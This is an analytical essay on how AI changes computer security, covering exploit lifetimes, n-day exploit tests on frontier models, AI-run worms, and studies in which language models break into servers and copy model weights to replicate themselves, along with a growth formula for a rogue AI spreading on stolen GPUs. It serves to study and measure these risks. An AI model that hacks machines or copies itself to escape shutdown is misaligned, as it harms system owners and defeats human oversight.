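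Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks on a flaw rose after its disclosure, by as much as 100,000 times. The original attacker loses a secret way into well-defended networks, but many other attackers learn of the flaw and can use it against badly maintained ones.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and other attackers soon built it into two worms. WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, struck in May, 59 days after the patch. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, followed in June.

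Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been far worse. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

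By the usual definition, EternalBlue was already burned when these worms appeared, because the flaw was public and a patch was available. Yet its best-known and most destructive uses came after that point. The NSA still had the code after the leak, but now others could use it too.

Halstead and Righetti use the episode as a natural experiment. They define an elite exploit as one that needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. Two enormous attacks followed soon after some of these exploits leaked, so they argue that building such exploits is the main technical obstacle to destructive worms. They add that individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, and that states released the recent major ones.

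That last fact also weakens the inference from EternalBlue. The leak made the exploit available to every hacker, but the two worms that did the most damage came from states. The US and British governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea. The exploit may have been the hardest part to obtain, but the case does not show that a lone hacker who had it could have done as much damage.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records to estimate how much AI could add to the risk. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. The respondents considered a scenario in which a study finds that frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. In this scenario, anyone can also download the models and run them without safeguards. Under these conditions, the respondents'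 median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These figures are rough because the sample was tiny and respondents disagreed strongly about the skills of mid-level attackers and the willingness of states. All of them had also read an earlier version of the report, which may have biased their answers towards its conclusions. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because models became much better at building exploits in 2026.

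### Exploits built from patches

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then work out how to exploit machines that still run the old one. This used to take scarce experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-day flaws took a month or more to exploit.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far Anthropic's models had shortened this work. They gave the models 18 recent patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without the Windows source code. They turned off the models' safeguards and made three attempts at each step. An exploit had to work on the unpatched version to count as a success. For Firefox, they also checked that it failed on the patched version.

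Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, built working exploits for eight of the Firefox flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. It also built eight Windows exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each on average. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, built two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, likewise call Mythos Preview a step change and highlight its ability to combine small footholds into a complete attack.

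None of the 16 exploits was elite in Halstead and Righetti's sense. The Firefox exploits worked only against the JavaScript engine, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits required the attacker to already have access to the machine. A worm like WannaCry needs much more than either kind provides. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a real campaign involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

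Even so, the speed matters because well-run patching is slower. Mozilla publishes its fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends them to users, with a median delay of 19 days for the flaws in the test. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Medical devices and industrial equipment can take far longer to patch.

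The earlier example shows how much an attacker gains by starting early. Suppose an attacker can take over 1,000 machines a day when none are patched, and starts either half a day after the patch comes out or 59 days after, as WannaCry did.

| Average time to install the patch | Machines taken if attacks start after 12 hours | If they start after 59 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 29,500 | About 4,200 |
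| 7 days | About 6,500 | 1 or 2 |

An average patching time of a week protects almost completely against an attacker who needs two months. If the attacker needs only half a day, it still prevents more than three-quarters of the losses that would occur with a 30-day average, but thousands of machines are still compromised. The calculation assumes that machines install patches at a constant rate, but some never install them, so late attacks compromise more machines than the table suggests.

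It is less clear whether real attackers have sped up as much as the laboratory results would allow. Hive Security (2026) reports that 31% of the data breaches in Verizon's 2026 survey began with software flaws, the most common way into organisations. That figure shows how much attackers rely on exploits, but not how soon after disclosure they used them.

### Cheaper exploits and shorter lives

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that if people put more effort into finding flaws, any given exploit would have lower persistence, because someone else would be more likely to find the same flaw and tell the target. Owners would therefore use their exploits sooner and for lower stakes. Prices would fall because supply would grow and each exploit would be worth less. Axelrod and Iliev were writing about a growing market in zero-days, some of which reportedly sold for over $100,000, but the reasoning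 applies equally to AI.

Cheaper discovery also makes exploits more disposable, even if they last just as long when left unused. In their model, an owner who loses a weapon loses its whole future value, V. If the owner can replace it at a lower cost, c, the expected loss from exposure is only w(P − S)c. In the die example, the owner of the everlasting weapon waited for a 4 because the weapon was worth 7.69. If a replacement cost 2, the expected loss from exposure would drop from about 3.5 to 0.9, and the owner should attack every year, even at the lowest stakes.

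The evidence that exploits are disposable is stronger than the evidence that they have shorter lives. Xiao and colleagues directly measured the cost of new n-day exploits and found it was low. New zero-days also require finding a flaw, but there seem to be many to find. Axelrod and Iliev cite a count of more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and 800 in Chrome over three years, and new versions keep adding more.

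The available measurements of how long a zero-day stays secret all predate capable AI. There is good reason to expect that time to fall, because attackers and defenders who search the same code with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws. Rediscovery rates would then rise above the 13% a year in the older data. A rate of 50% a year would cut the median life from about five years to one. But rediscovery shortens an exploit's life only if the finder reports the flaw and the maker fixes it, and two attackers who find the same flaw can both keep it secret.

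After disclosure, AI lengthens an exploit's useful life, because attackers can start using it within hours instead of weeks, while slow operators patch no sooner than before. Overall, AI probably shortens the time an exploit stays secret but makes it more dangerous once it is disclosed and becomes an n-day. For an attacker who wants a few well-defended targets, this makes exploits more like ammunition that must keep being replaced. An attacker who wants as many machines as possible can keep using a disclosed exploit until operators install the patch.

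## Whether captured machines add to the attacker's strength

An attacker can use one exploit on any number of machines at once, but each captured machine has limited processor time. If the attacker uses too much of it, the owner may notice and remove the malware. Malware that sends a few messages an hour takes almost nothing from the owner, because most computers are idle much of the time. A large AI model is harder to hide, since it can fill most of the memory of an expensive chip that the owner bought for other work.

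### Capture, eviction and recapture

Capturing machines changes the balance between the two sides faster than destroying them, because each capture takes a machine from the defenders and gives it to the attacker. Suppose the attacker starts with 50,000 of the million machines and the defenders have the rest. If the attacker destroys 450,000 defended machines, the defenders still have 500,000, ten times as many as the attacker. If the attacker captures those 450,000 instead, each side has 500,000. Cleaning a captured machine has the reverse effect, because the attacker loses it and the defenders get a working machine back.

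A captured machine is also easier to win back than a soldier, because it runs commands from whoever controls its command channel, and defenders can sometimes take over that channel. Police did this in January 2021 to Emotet, then one of the largest botnets (networks of compromised machines under one controller). Police forces from eight countries took control of the several hundred servers that sent commands to Emotet's machines, and redirected the machines to police servers. They also used that connection to send an update that removed the malware on 25 April.

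The US Department of Justice estimated that the botnet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. It returned in November 2021, starting from machines that another piece of malware, TrickBot, already controlled. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 infected machines since the return, which is 8% of the earlier figure but over a shorter period. The operators could start capturing machines again after losing their old ones because they still had the code and the skill to use it.

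The takedown worked because the machines depended on central servers. An AI that runs on the captured machines does not need central servers, so defenders might have to find and remove its copies one by one.

### Processing power and reach

Almost any device can send spam or flood a website with traffic, so an ordinary botnet can use nearly everything it captures. A rogue AI also needs somewhere to run its model. Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and most computers have only a small GPU or none.

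Machines that cannot run the model can still help the attacker reach other computers. A captured printer inside a company, for example, may contact computers that a firewall hides from the internet. Captured machines may also hold passwords that work elsewhere. But the hundredth printer in the same company probably gives access to few computers that the first did not, whereas a hundred GPUs can work on about a hundred times as many attacks as one.

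Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that runs a freely downloadable language model on captured machines with a large enough GPU. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to the stronger ones. Older worms carry a fixed set of exploits, but this one uses the model to examine each target, identify a likely weakness and write an attack. If the attack fails, the worm tries another.

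### Fifteen trials on 33 hosts

Guan and colleagues released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran 15 seven-day trials without human intervention. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 hosts and got working copies of itself running on 20.4.

They write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network and copied itself to 61.8% of it. The second figure is correct, but the first should be 70.0%, because the worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 hosts. The 73.8% seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws identified. The mistake is small and does not affect the number of copies.

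Only 44% of single attempts gave the worm full control, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. The worm made up for this because different copies kept returning to the difficult hosts. Three hosts had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Using published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw would therefore not stop this worm the way it can stop a worm with a single exploit.

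The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, and the worm took about five days to reach half of the network. If every captured machine had added equally to the attack, early growth should have been exponential. The design of the test helps explain why it was not. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for all 15 trials, so they ran the model on a shared pool outside the test network. Capturing a GPU machine therefore gave the worm no extra processing power for its model. Every host could also reach every other from the start, so captured machines did not give the worm access to new targets. They mainly added passwords and places to run more copies of the worm's control program, and all the copies shared the same GPU pool.

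In a separate test, the worm had to set up the model on captured machines with real GPUs. It was given the administrator passwords in advance and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Copying only the control program succeeded in 30. Guan and colleagues tested both spreading and setting up the model, but they did not test whether a worm could spread for a week using only stolen processors. They also say that surviving copies can retake hosts that defenders have cleaned, but the trials could not test this because nobody was cleaning hosts.

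### Models that copy models

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that combined these steps. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, asked agents to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, then copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up most of its size) and the software to run it. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

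| Model running the attack | Refused | Successful copies in other runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 | 33% |

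Leaving out refusals is reasonable when the question is what a rogue AI could do, since it would have no reason to refuse. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone can download, because they couldn't reach their own weights on their companies' servers. Only the Qwen models therefore show self-replication. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 shows how much better models became at the hacking and installation in nine months.

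Air and colleagues also had copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack new servers. The copies succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. A worm can still spread at such low rates because each copy can try repeatedly. To produce more than one successor on average, a copy must make 17 attempts before someone removes it if the success rate is 6%, or four if the rate is 33%.

In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from one prompt and spread through three further servers, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or less than an hour per server. In the trials by Guan and colleagues, the worm took over a new host about every seven hours until it had half of the network, even with several copies working at once. However, each copy of Qwen already had the name of its next target, and the target had a flaw that was easy to exploit, so its time shows how fast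 a model can break in and install itself when it hardly has to search.

### Cheap devices without a data centre

A rogue AI might also avoid expensive GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, consider devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the replication steps, but made mistakes when combining them.

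GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match them by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators might follow soon after. They expect these replicators to be hard to shut down but possibly slow to spread, with a doubling time of days.

Spreading a model over several devices partly solves the problem of fitting it onto weak hardware. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers connected 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

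That is very slow for an attacker that has to reason about each target. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of calls to its model for every host. Suppose an attack takes 200 calls and each produces 300 tokens. The 15 boxes would need about 43 hours for one target. To run a second copy of the model, they would have to capture 15 more boxes, which would take 27 days if they had to work out each attack from scratch. But if all the boxes were the same product, the attack that worked on the first would probably work on the other 14, and the doubling time could be about two days. Weak hardware is thus less of an obstacle where many devices share a flaw.

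In a separate test of spreading, which Saxton also describes, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers had left a connection on each device open without a password, and they treat the result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers removed some security steps. Such devices would have to run small models, and the models that succeeded at the whole process were larger.

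Saxton tried a much smaller model, with one billion parameters, on the home computer that controls his lights. It followed his three rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list and does not exist. This was an informal test of one model, but an error of that kind could waste many hours for an attacker running at a fraction of a token per second.

### Easy targets and conspicuous traffic

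Critics have focused on how easy the test networks were to attack. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the offensive-security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly", though he still sees value in the Palisade research. The description is fair, because each server in the Palisade tests had one simple flaw and no further defences. In the trials by Guan and colleagues, every host had at least one planted flaw, and no software was in place to block the worm.

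Guan and colleagues reply that the flaws were realistic. They chose the flaws from standard lists of weaknesses that attackers use, and argue that most real attacks rely on known flaws and poor configuration rather than zero-days. They wanted to test whether the worm could reason about different targets. They attribute its failures to the limits of a small model, and think better models will overcome them.

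This is good evidence that such a worm could exist, but it doesn't show how fast one would spread. If only one host in ten had a usable flaw, and the worm spent as long on each failed attempt as on a successful one, it would capture hosts at a tenth of the rate it would if every host had such a flaw. Guan and colleagues also did not try to hide the worm, so it left traces that defenders could look for with ordinary monitoring. A real attacker would probably hide it better, but would also face defenders who were looking for it.

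They also argue that the shared GPU pool did not inflate the number of hosts the worm reached, because a copy that could not set up its own model would fall back on a machine that already had one. They accept that the pool may have made the worm faster than one starting from a single GPU.

The size of the models is another problem for an attacker. The Slammer worm fitted into a single packet, but at two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes and Qwen3.5-122B takes up 244. Sending the smaller model takes about seven minutes at a gigabit per second, or six hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

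The experiments show two ways to reduce this traffic. Guan and colleagues' worm sends the model only to machines with a suitable GPU. In the Palisade tests, some agents chose to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, so the attacking machine didn't have to send them. But the download is just as large, and it would stand out more on a hospital's network than on the network of a company that works with AI.

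Neither approach gets a rogue AI's own weights onto new machines if those weights are secret and the model needs many GPUs at once. One expert in Live Science thinks a model as powerful as Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need. Such an AI could still send out a smaller public model to capture machines, as the Claude agents did with Qwen. The captured machines would provide reach and some processing power, but would not run copies of the more capable AI.

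Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The sharp rise in success rates supports his concern that we are moving toward that point, but it does not show how close we are, since defenders in these experiments never tried to shut anything down. Zhou and Freeman are more cautious about the present and write that there is not yet "a full rogue replicator".

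### Zero marginal cost

Guan and colleagues argue that because their worm runs on stolen computing power, its marginal cost, the cost of infecting one more machine, is zero. In money, this is nearly true, but as they acknowledge, it was nearly true of WannaCry too. The difference is that their worm can also tailor an attack to a particular company at almost no extra cost, because it uses stolen hardware to do work that used to require skilled people for each attack.

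But the worm still uses processor time to spread. A GPU that is working out how to attack one host cannot use the same time to attack another. Spreading also leaves a rogue AI less computing power for other work, and that power may be the main thing it wants from the machines.

Stolen computing power makes growth self-financing if each captured machine that runs the model leads, on average, to the capture of more than one other such machine before its operator cleans it. This is the reproduction number again, counted only over machines that can run the model:

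R = c × g × d × T.

Here c is the number of hosts the worm captures per day for each GPU it controls, g is the share of hosts with a suitable GPU, d is the chance that the worm can set up the model on such a host, and T is the average number of days before the operator cleans that host.

The trials by Guan and colleagues give rough values for the first three. The worm reached half of 33 hosts in five days, or 3.3 a day. Each trial had the equivalent of two GPUs, so c is about 1.65. Five of the 33 hosts counted as GPU machines, so g is about 15%. In the separate test, d was 68.8%. The table keeps c and d fixed and shows what happens when suitable GPUs are rarer. It assumes that the worm never runs out of hosts to attack and does not seek out GPU machines.

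| Hosts with a suitable GPU | Doubling time with no cleaning | Growth stops if average cleaning time is below |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 days | 6 days |
| 5% | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1% | 61 days | 88 days |

The times in the table are not forecasts, because c comes from an undefended network full of flaws. If captures were ten times slower, they would be ten times longer. A more capable AI model or a worm that targeted GPU machines first would shorten them.

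The formula also suggests that defenders should start with the machines that run the model, since cleaning one removes part of its capacity to attack. Cleaning a hundred infected printers does little to slow the worm if other machines give it the same reach. The machines that run the model should also be easier to find, because they are expensive, their owners usually want to use them, and a model that occupies the GPU leaves less of it for the owner's work.

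Limited bandwidth rules out anything like Slammer's ten-minute spread, since even a small model takes minutes or hours to copy. But a six-hour transfer would hardly delay a worm that doubles every four days, so the greater risk to the attacker is that someone notices the traffic.

The numbers in the formula are very different for cheap devices. A TV box has so little processing power that c is tiny, and one copy of the model may need 15 of them. But almost every captured box can contribute, and few people check a TV box for malware. An infected box may stay infected until its owner throws it away, so even a slow replicator has years to find the next 15.

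## Whether more compute makes the defender safer

A rogue AI running on a few thousand TV boxes would face defenders with vastly more computing power. That power helps them only if they use it to find flaws, write patches, watch networks for intruders and clean compromised machines, and each of these jobs includes steps that more compute doesn't speed up.

An AI model can search code day and night, but somebody has to check whether the flaws it reports are real. It can write a patch in minutes, but the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to review and release the patch, and operators have to install it. Monitoring produces false alarms, and if each of 950,000 machines raised one every 1,000 days, defenders would have to investigate about 950 a day. AI can take over much of that work, and Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out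 that defenders could then make their alarms more sensitive. But extra monitoring helps little if every copy of the AI model overlooks the same intruder, and in the CNA model a stealthy enough intruder can evade even a hundred tools. Defenders can clean a machine quickly once they know it is compromised and can reach it, but often they don't know, or the machine belongs to someone else.

The steps that extra compute doesn't speed up limit how much it can help. Suppose finding a flaw takes 10 days, writing the patch takes 20 and installing it takes 30. If ten times as much compute cut finding and writing to three days in total, the flaw would stay open for 33 days instead of 60, because installing the patch would still take 30.

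### One patch for every machine

The defenders' main advantage is that a patch, like an exploit, is non-rival, so whoever writes it can give it to a million machines with almost no extra work. Unlike an exploit, a patch stays useful after the other side notices it. An attacker can study the patch to learn about the flaw, but can't use that knowledge against machines that have installed it. A patch also doesn't wear out, though a later change to the code can bring the flaw back.

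Finding a flaw helps attackers as much as defenders, and someone can steal a defender's list of unfixed flaws and use it. But rewriting code to remove flaws is not an offensive act, as Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out.

However, a patch does nothing until operators install it, and every machine is a possible way in for an attacker. If one machine in 10,000 misses a patch, a network of 950,000 has 95 unpatched machines, and a defender with a larger majority would have more. The danger depends on what the attacker can reach from those machines.

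Shared software also makes machines fail together. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit. If all 950,000 run different software, about 9,500 of them are exploitable. If they all run the same software, there is a 99% chance that none is exploitable and a 1% chance that all are. The average number of exploitable machines is the same, but with shared software the defenders can lose their whole majority at once. Shared software also lets them fix every machine with one patch, while the 9,500 different programs would need one each.

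### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio of attack to defence investment needed for a successful attack can change with the amounts invested. Earlier writers often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if it takes $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence, it should take $6 million to overcome $2 million. The paper uses a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments.

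Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker goes around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, growing investment first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps in the defence, and later the defender, who eventually covers everything. They call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

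For software, let N be the number of flaws, A the number the attacker's effort would find and D the number the defender's would. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of them. The table applies the formula to software with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the defender makes 19 times the effort |
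|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 21 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A majority of 19 to 1 divides the attacker's zero-days by 19 at every level, but it doesn't remove the peak in the middle. The number of flaws in the software matters just as much. With 10,000 flaws, the attacker could expect about 130 zero-days at the peak, and the defender would have to find 9,981 of the flaws to bring the expected number of zero-days below one.

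In the model, each side finds flaws independently of the other, nobody adds new flaws, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions leave the overall pattern intact. The defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might make this overlap more common. This is a reason to expect AI to help defenders sooner than in the table.

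New flaws are a bigger problem. The defender can reach the bottom of the table only by finding flaws faster than developers add them. Otherwise the conflict may look more like Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile defence example, in which some missiles always get through and doubling both sides' missiles doubles the hits. AI also writes more software, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses a prediction that defenders will have more products to protect, and more complex ones.

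The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it, although the attacker can still use it as an n-day. The defender can therefore lose machines even when the attacker has no zero-days.

### The race to find each flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the flaws each side has found by the end of a period. Who finds a flaw first also matters, because an attacker who finds it first can use it before the defender finds it.

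Suppose defenders have 95% of the compute, both sides search equally efficiently, and each finds flaws at random at a rate proportional to its compute. The defender then finds any given flaw first with probability 0.95. For n independent flaws, the chance that the attacker finds none of them first is

0.95ⁿ.

If the defenders have 95% of the compute, and each side's chance of finding any given flaw first equals its share of compute, independently of the other flaws, then with 100 flaws the attacker finds five first on average. The defenders' chance of finding all 100 first is about 0.6%. They would need a compute majority of about 144 to 1 to make that chance even.

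Slow patching lets the attacker get more of the flaws. Suppose the attacker would take 1,000 days on average to find a given flaw, so the defenders take about 53, and a patch reaches machines 44 days after the defenders find the flaw. The chance that the patch arrives in time is 0.95 × e^(−44/1,000), or 0.91. The attacker now gets nine of the 100 flaws instead of five.

Removing flaws before the attacker starts looking helps more than a larger majority. If the defenders have already fixed 90 of the 100 flaws, their chance of finding each of the other ten before the attacker does rises to 60%, and a majority of 14 to 1 is enough for an even chance. At the same rate of search, the defenders would need a head start of about four months to fix 90% in advance, plus the time to install the patches. Doubling that head start would leave one flaw, which the defenders would have a 95% chance of finding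 first.

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start with Project Glasswing. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), companies and open-source groups have had access to Mythos since April 2026 to look for flaws in critical software. But head starts are temporary, and Anthropic considers another AI model, GLM-5.3, similar to Mythos in its ability to build complete exploits. GLM-5.3's developer released it without meaningful safeguards.

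Layered defences also change the odds. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker finds at least one flaw in every layer before the defender does. The table shows the chance that the attacker fails to do this in at least one layer, so the defence holds.

| Layers | If 100 flaws are divided equally among the layers | If every layer has 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 15% | 1.2% |
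| 5 | 89% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 5.8% |

Extra layers of defense help a lot if each has few flaws, but hardly at all if each is as faulty as the original program. A small, simple barrier that defenders have checked thoroughly is therefore worth more than several large security products.

### Blockade and delay

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studies what happens to layered defences as attacks multiply. When a worm or botnet attacks a target today, its attempts usually all fail or all succeed because they are identical. An AI might vary each attempt, so a defence that has stopped a thousand attempts could still fail against the next.

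In what Lohn calls a blockade, the defenders rely on at least one defence to hold. If each of n defences fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

When this chance is small, it is close to N × pⁿ. The risk therefore grows in proportion to the number of attacks, while each extra defence multiplies it by p. In Lohn's example, ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time face five attacks, and the chance of a breach is about 0.1%. If the number of attacks rose a millionfold, to five million, adding 17 more of these defences would keep the risk at least as low.

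The other strategy, delay, allows every defence to fail eventually, as long as someone catches the attacker first. If each defence takes a time τ to overcome and defenders detect intruders at the rate λ, a single attack gets past all n defences unnoticed with probability

e^(−λτn).

If λτ is 1, 21 defences keep the chance of any breach at 0.1% against a million attacks, and 35 do so against a trillion. When attack and defence speed up equally, λτ stays the same, though faster attackers can make more attempts. (Lohn's formula for the number of attempts has a slip that makes better detection reduce it. At λτ = 1, correcting this raises the number by a factor of 1.7, which less than one extra defence would offset.)

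Speeding up only one side matters far more. If attackers become ten times faster and detection does not, λτ falls to 0.1, and the defenders need 207 defences instead of 21 against a million attacks. Compute that speeds up detection is therefore especially valuable in a delay strategy. Defenders can also slow attackers without much compute, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting file transfer speeds.

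Lohn then considers attackers that learn. Each keeps trying a defence until it gives way and can pass it freely from then on. On average, this takes n(1 − p)/p failed attempts for n defences. If u is the chance that defenders miss any one attempt, the chance that at least one of M attackers succeeds unnoticed is

1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^M.

If 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the risk of a breach is just under 5%. Doubling the number of defences cuts that risk to about 1 in 50 million. But with only 15 defences, halving the chance of detection to 2.5% makes a breach almost certain.

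These formulas give defenders good reason to prefer many independent defences, but they describe a single target. If each defence fails 43% of the time, protecting every one of a million targets as reliably as one would take 17 more defences on each, and few household computers have anything like 27. The defences must also fail independently. If a flaw in a shared component has a 1% chance of disabling them all, adding defences cannot bring the risk below 1%. However, defenders benefit when a patch written after one attack also stops other attackers who rely on the same flaw, which Lohn leaves out.

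### More flaws than people can fix

AI now finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including many that nobody had checked independently, and maintainers had released fixes for 629. Anthropic says human checking limits the rate, and some confirmed flaws are still unreported.

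The backlog has grown even though maintainers are fixing more flaws. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The share fixed has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known fix, which more search would not reduce, has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones in two months, during which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. According to KIberblick, 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public record, whereas 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck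 sells data on flaws, and that neither count includes flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products.

Part of VulnCheck's criticism holds up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Maintainers have to spend time checking false reports as well as real ones. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, so they can't rely on Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first.

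VulnCheck also reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. That would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that automated tools overlap in what they find. But some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list.

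Filtering AI findings before reporting them helps maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick's own small programme checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Neither programme shows that checking can keep up with tens of thousands of findings. Much of the checking needs people today, but AI could take over more of it, as it has with the search for bugs.

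### Proofs that rule out a kind of flaw

However many flaws defenders find, they can't be sure how many are left. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, ready-made components that other programs use.

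The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzz tests can miss an input that causes a crash. Claude instead proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause one. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

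A proof checker, a small program that tests every step, rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to read those 180 million lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker makes it try again. Proofs avoid the human check that delays flaw reports, so defenders can turn compute into proofs much more directly. A proof that rules out one kind of flaw leaves none for the attacker to find, so the attacker's share of compute no longer matters for that kind.

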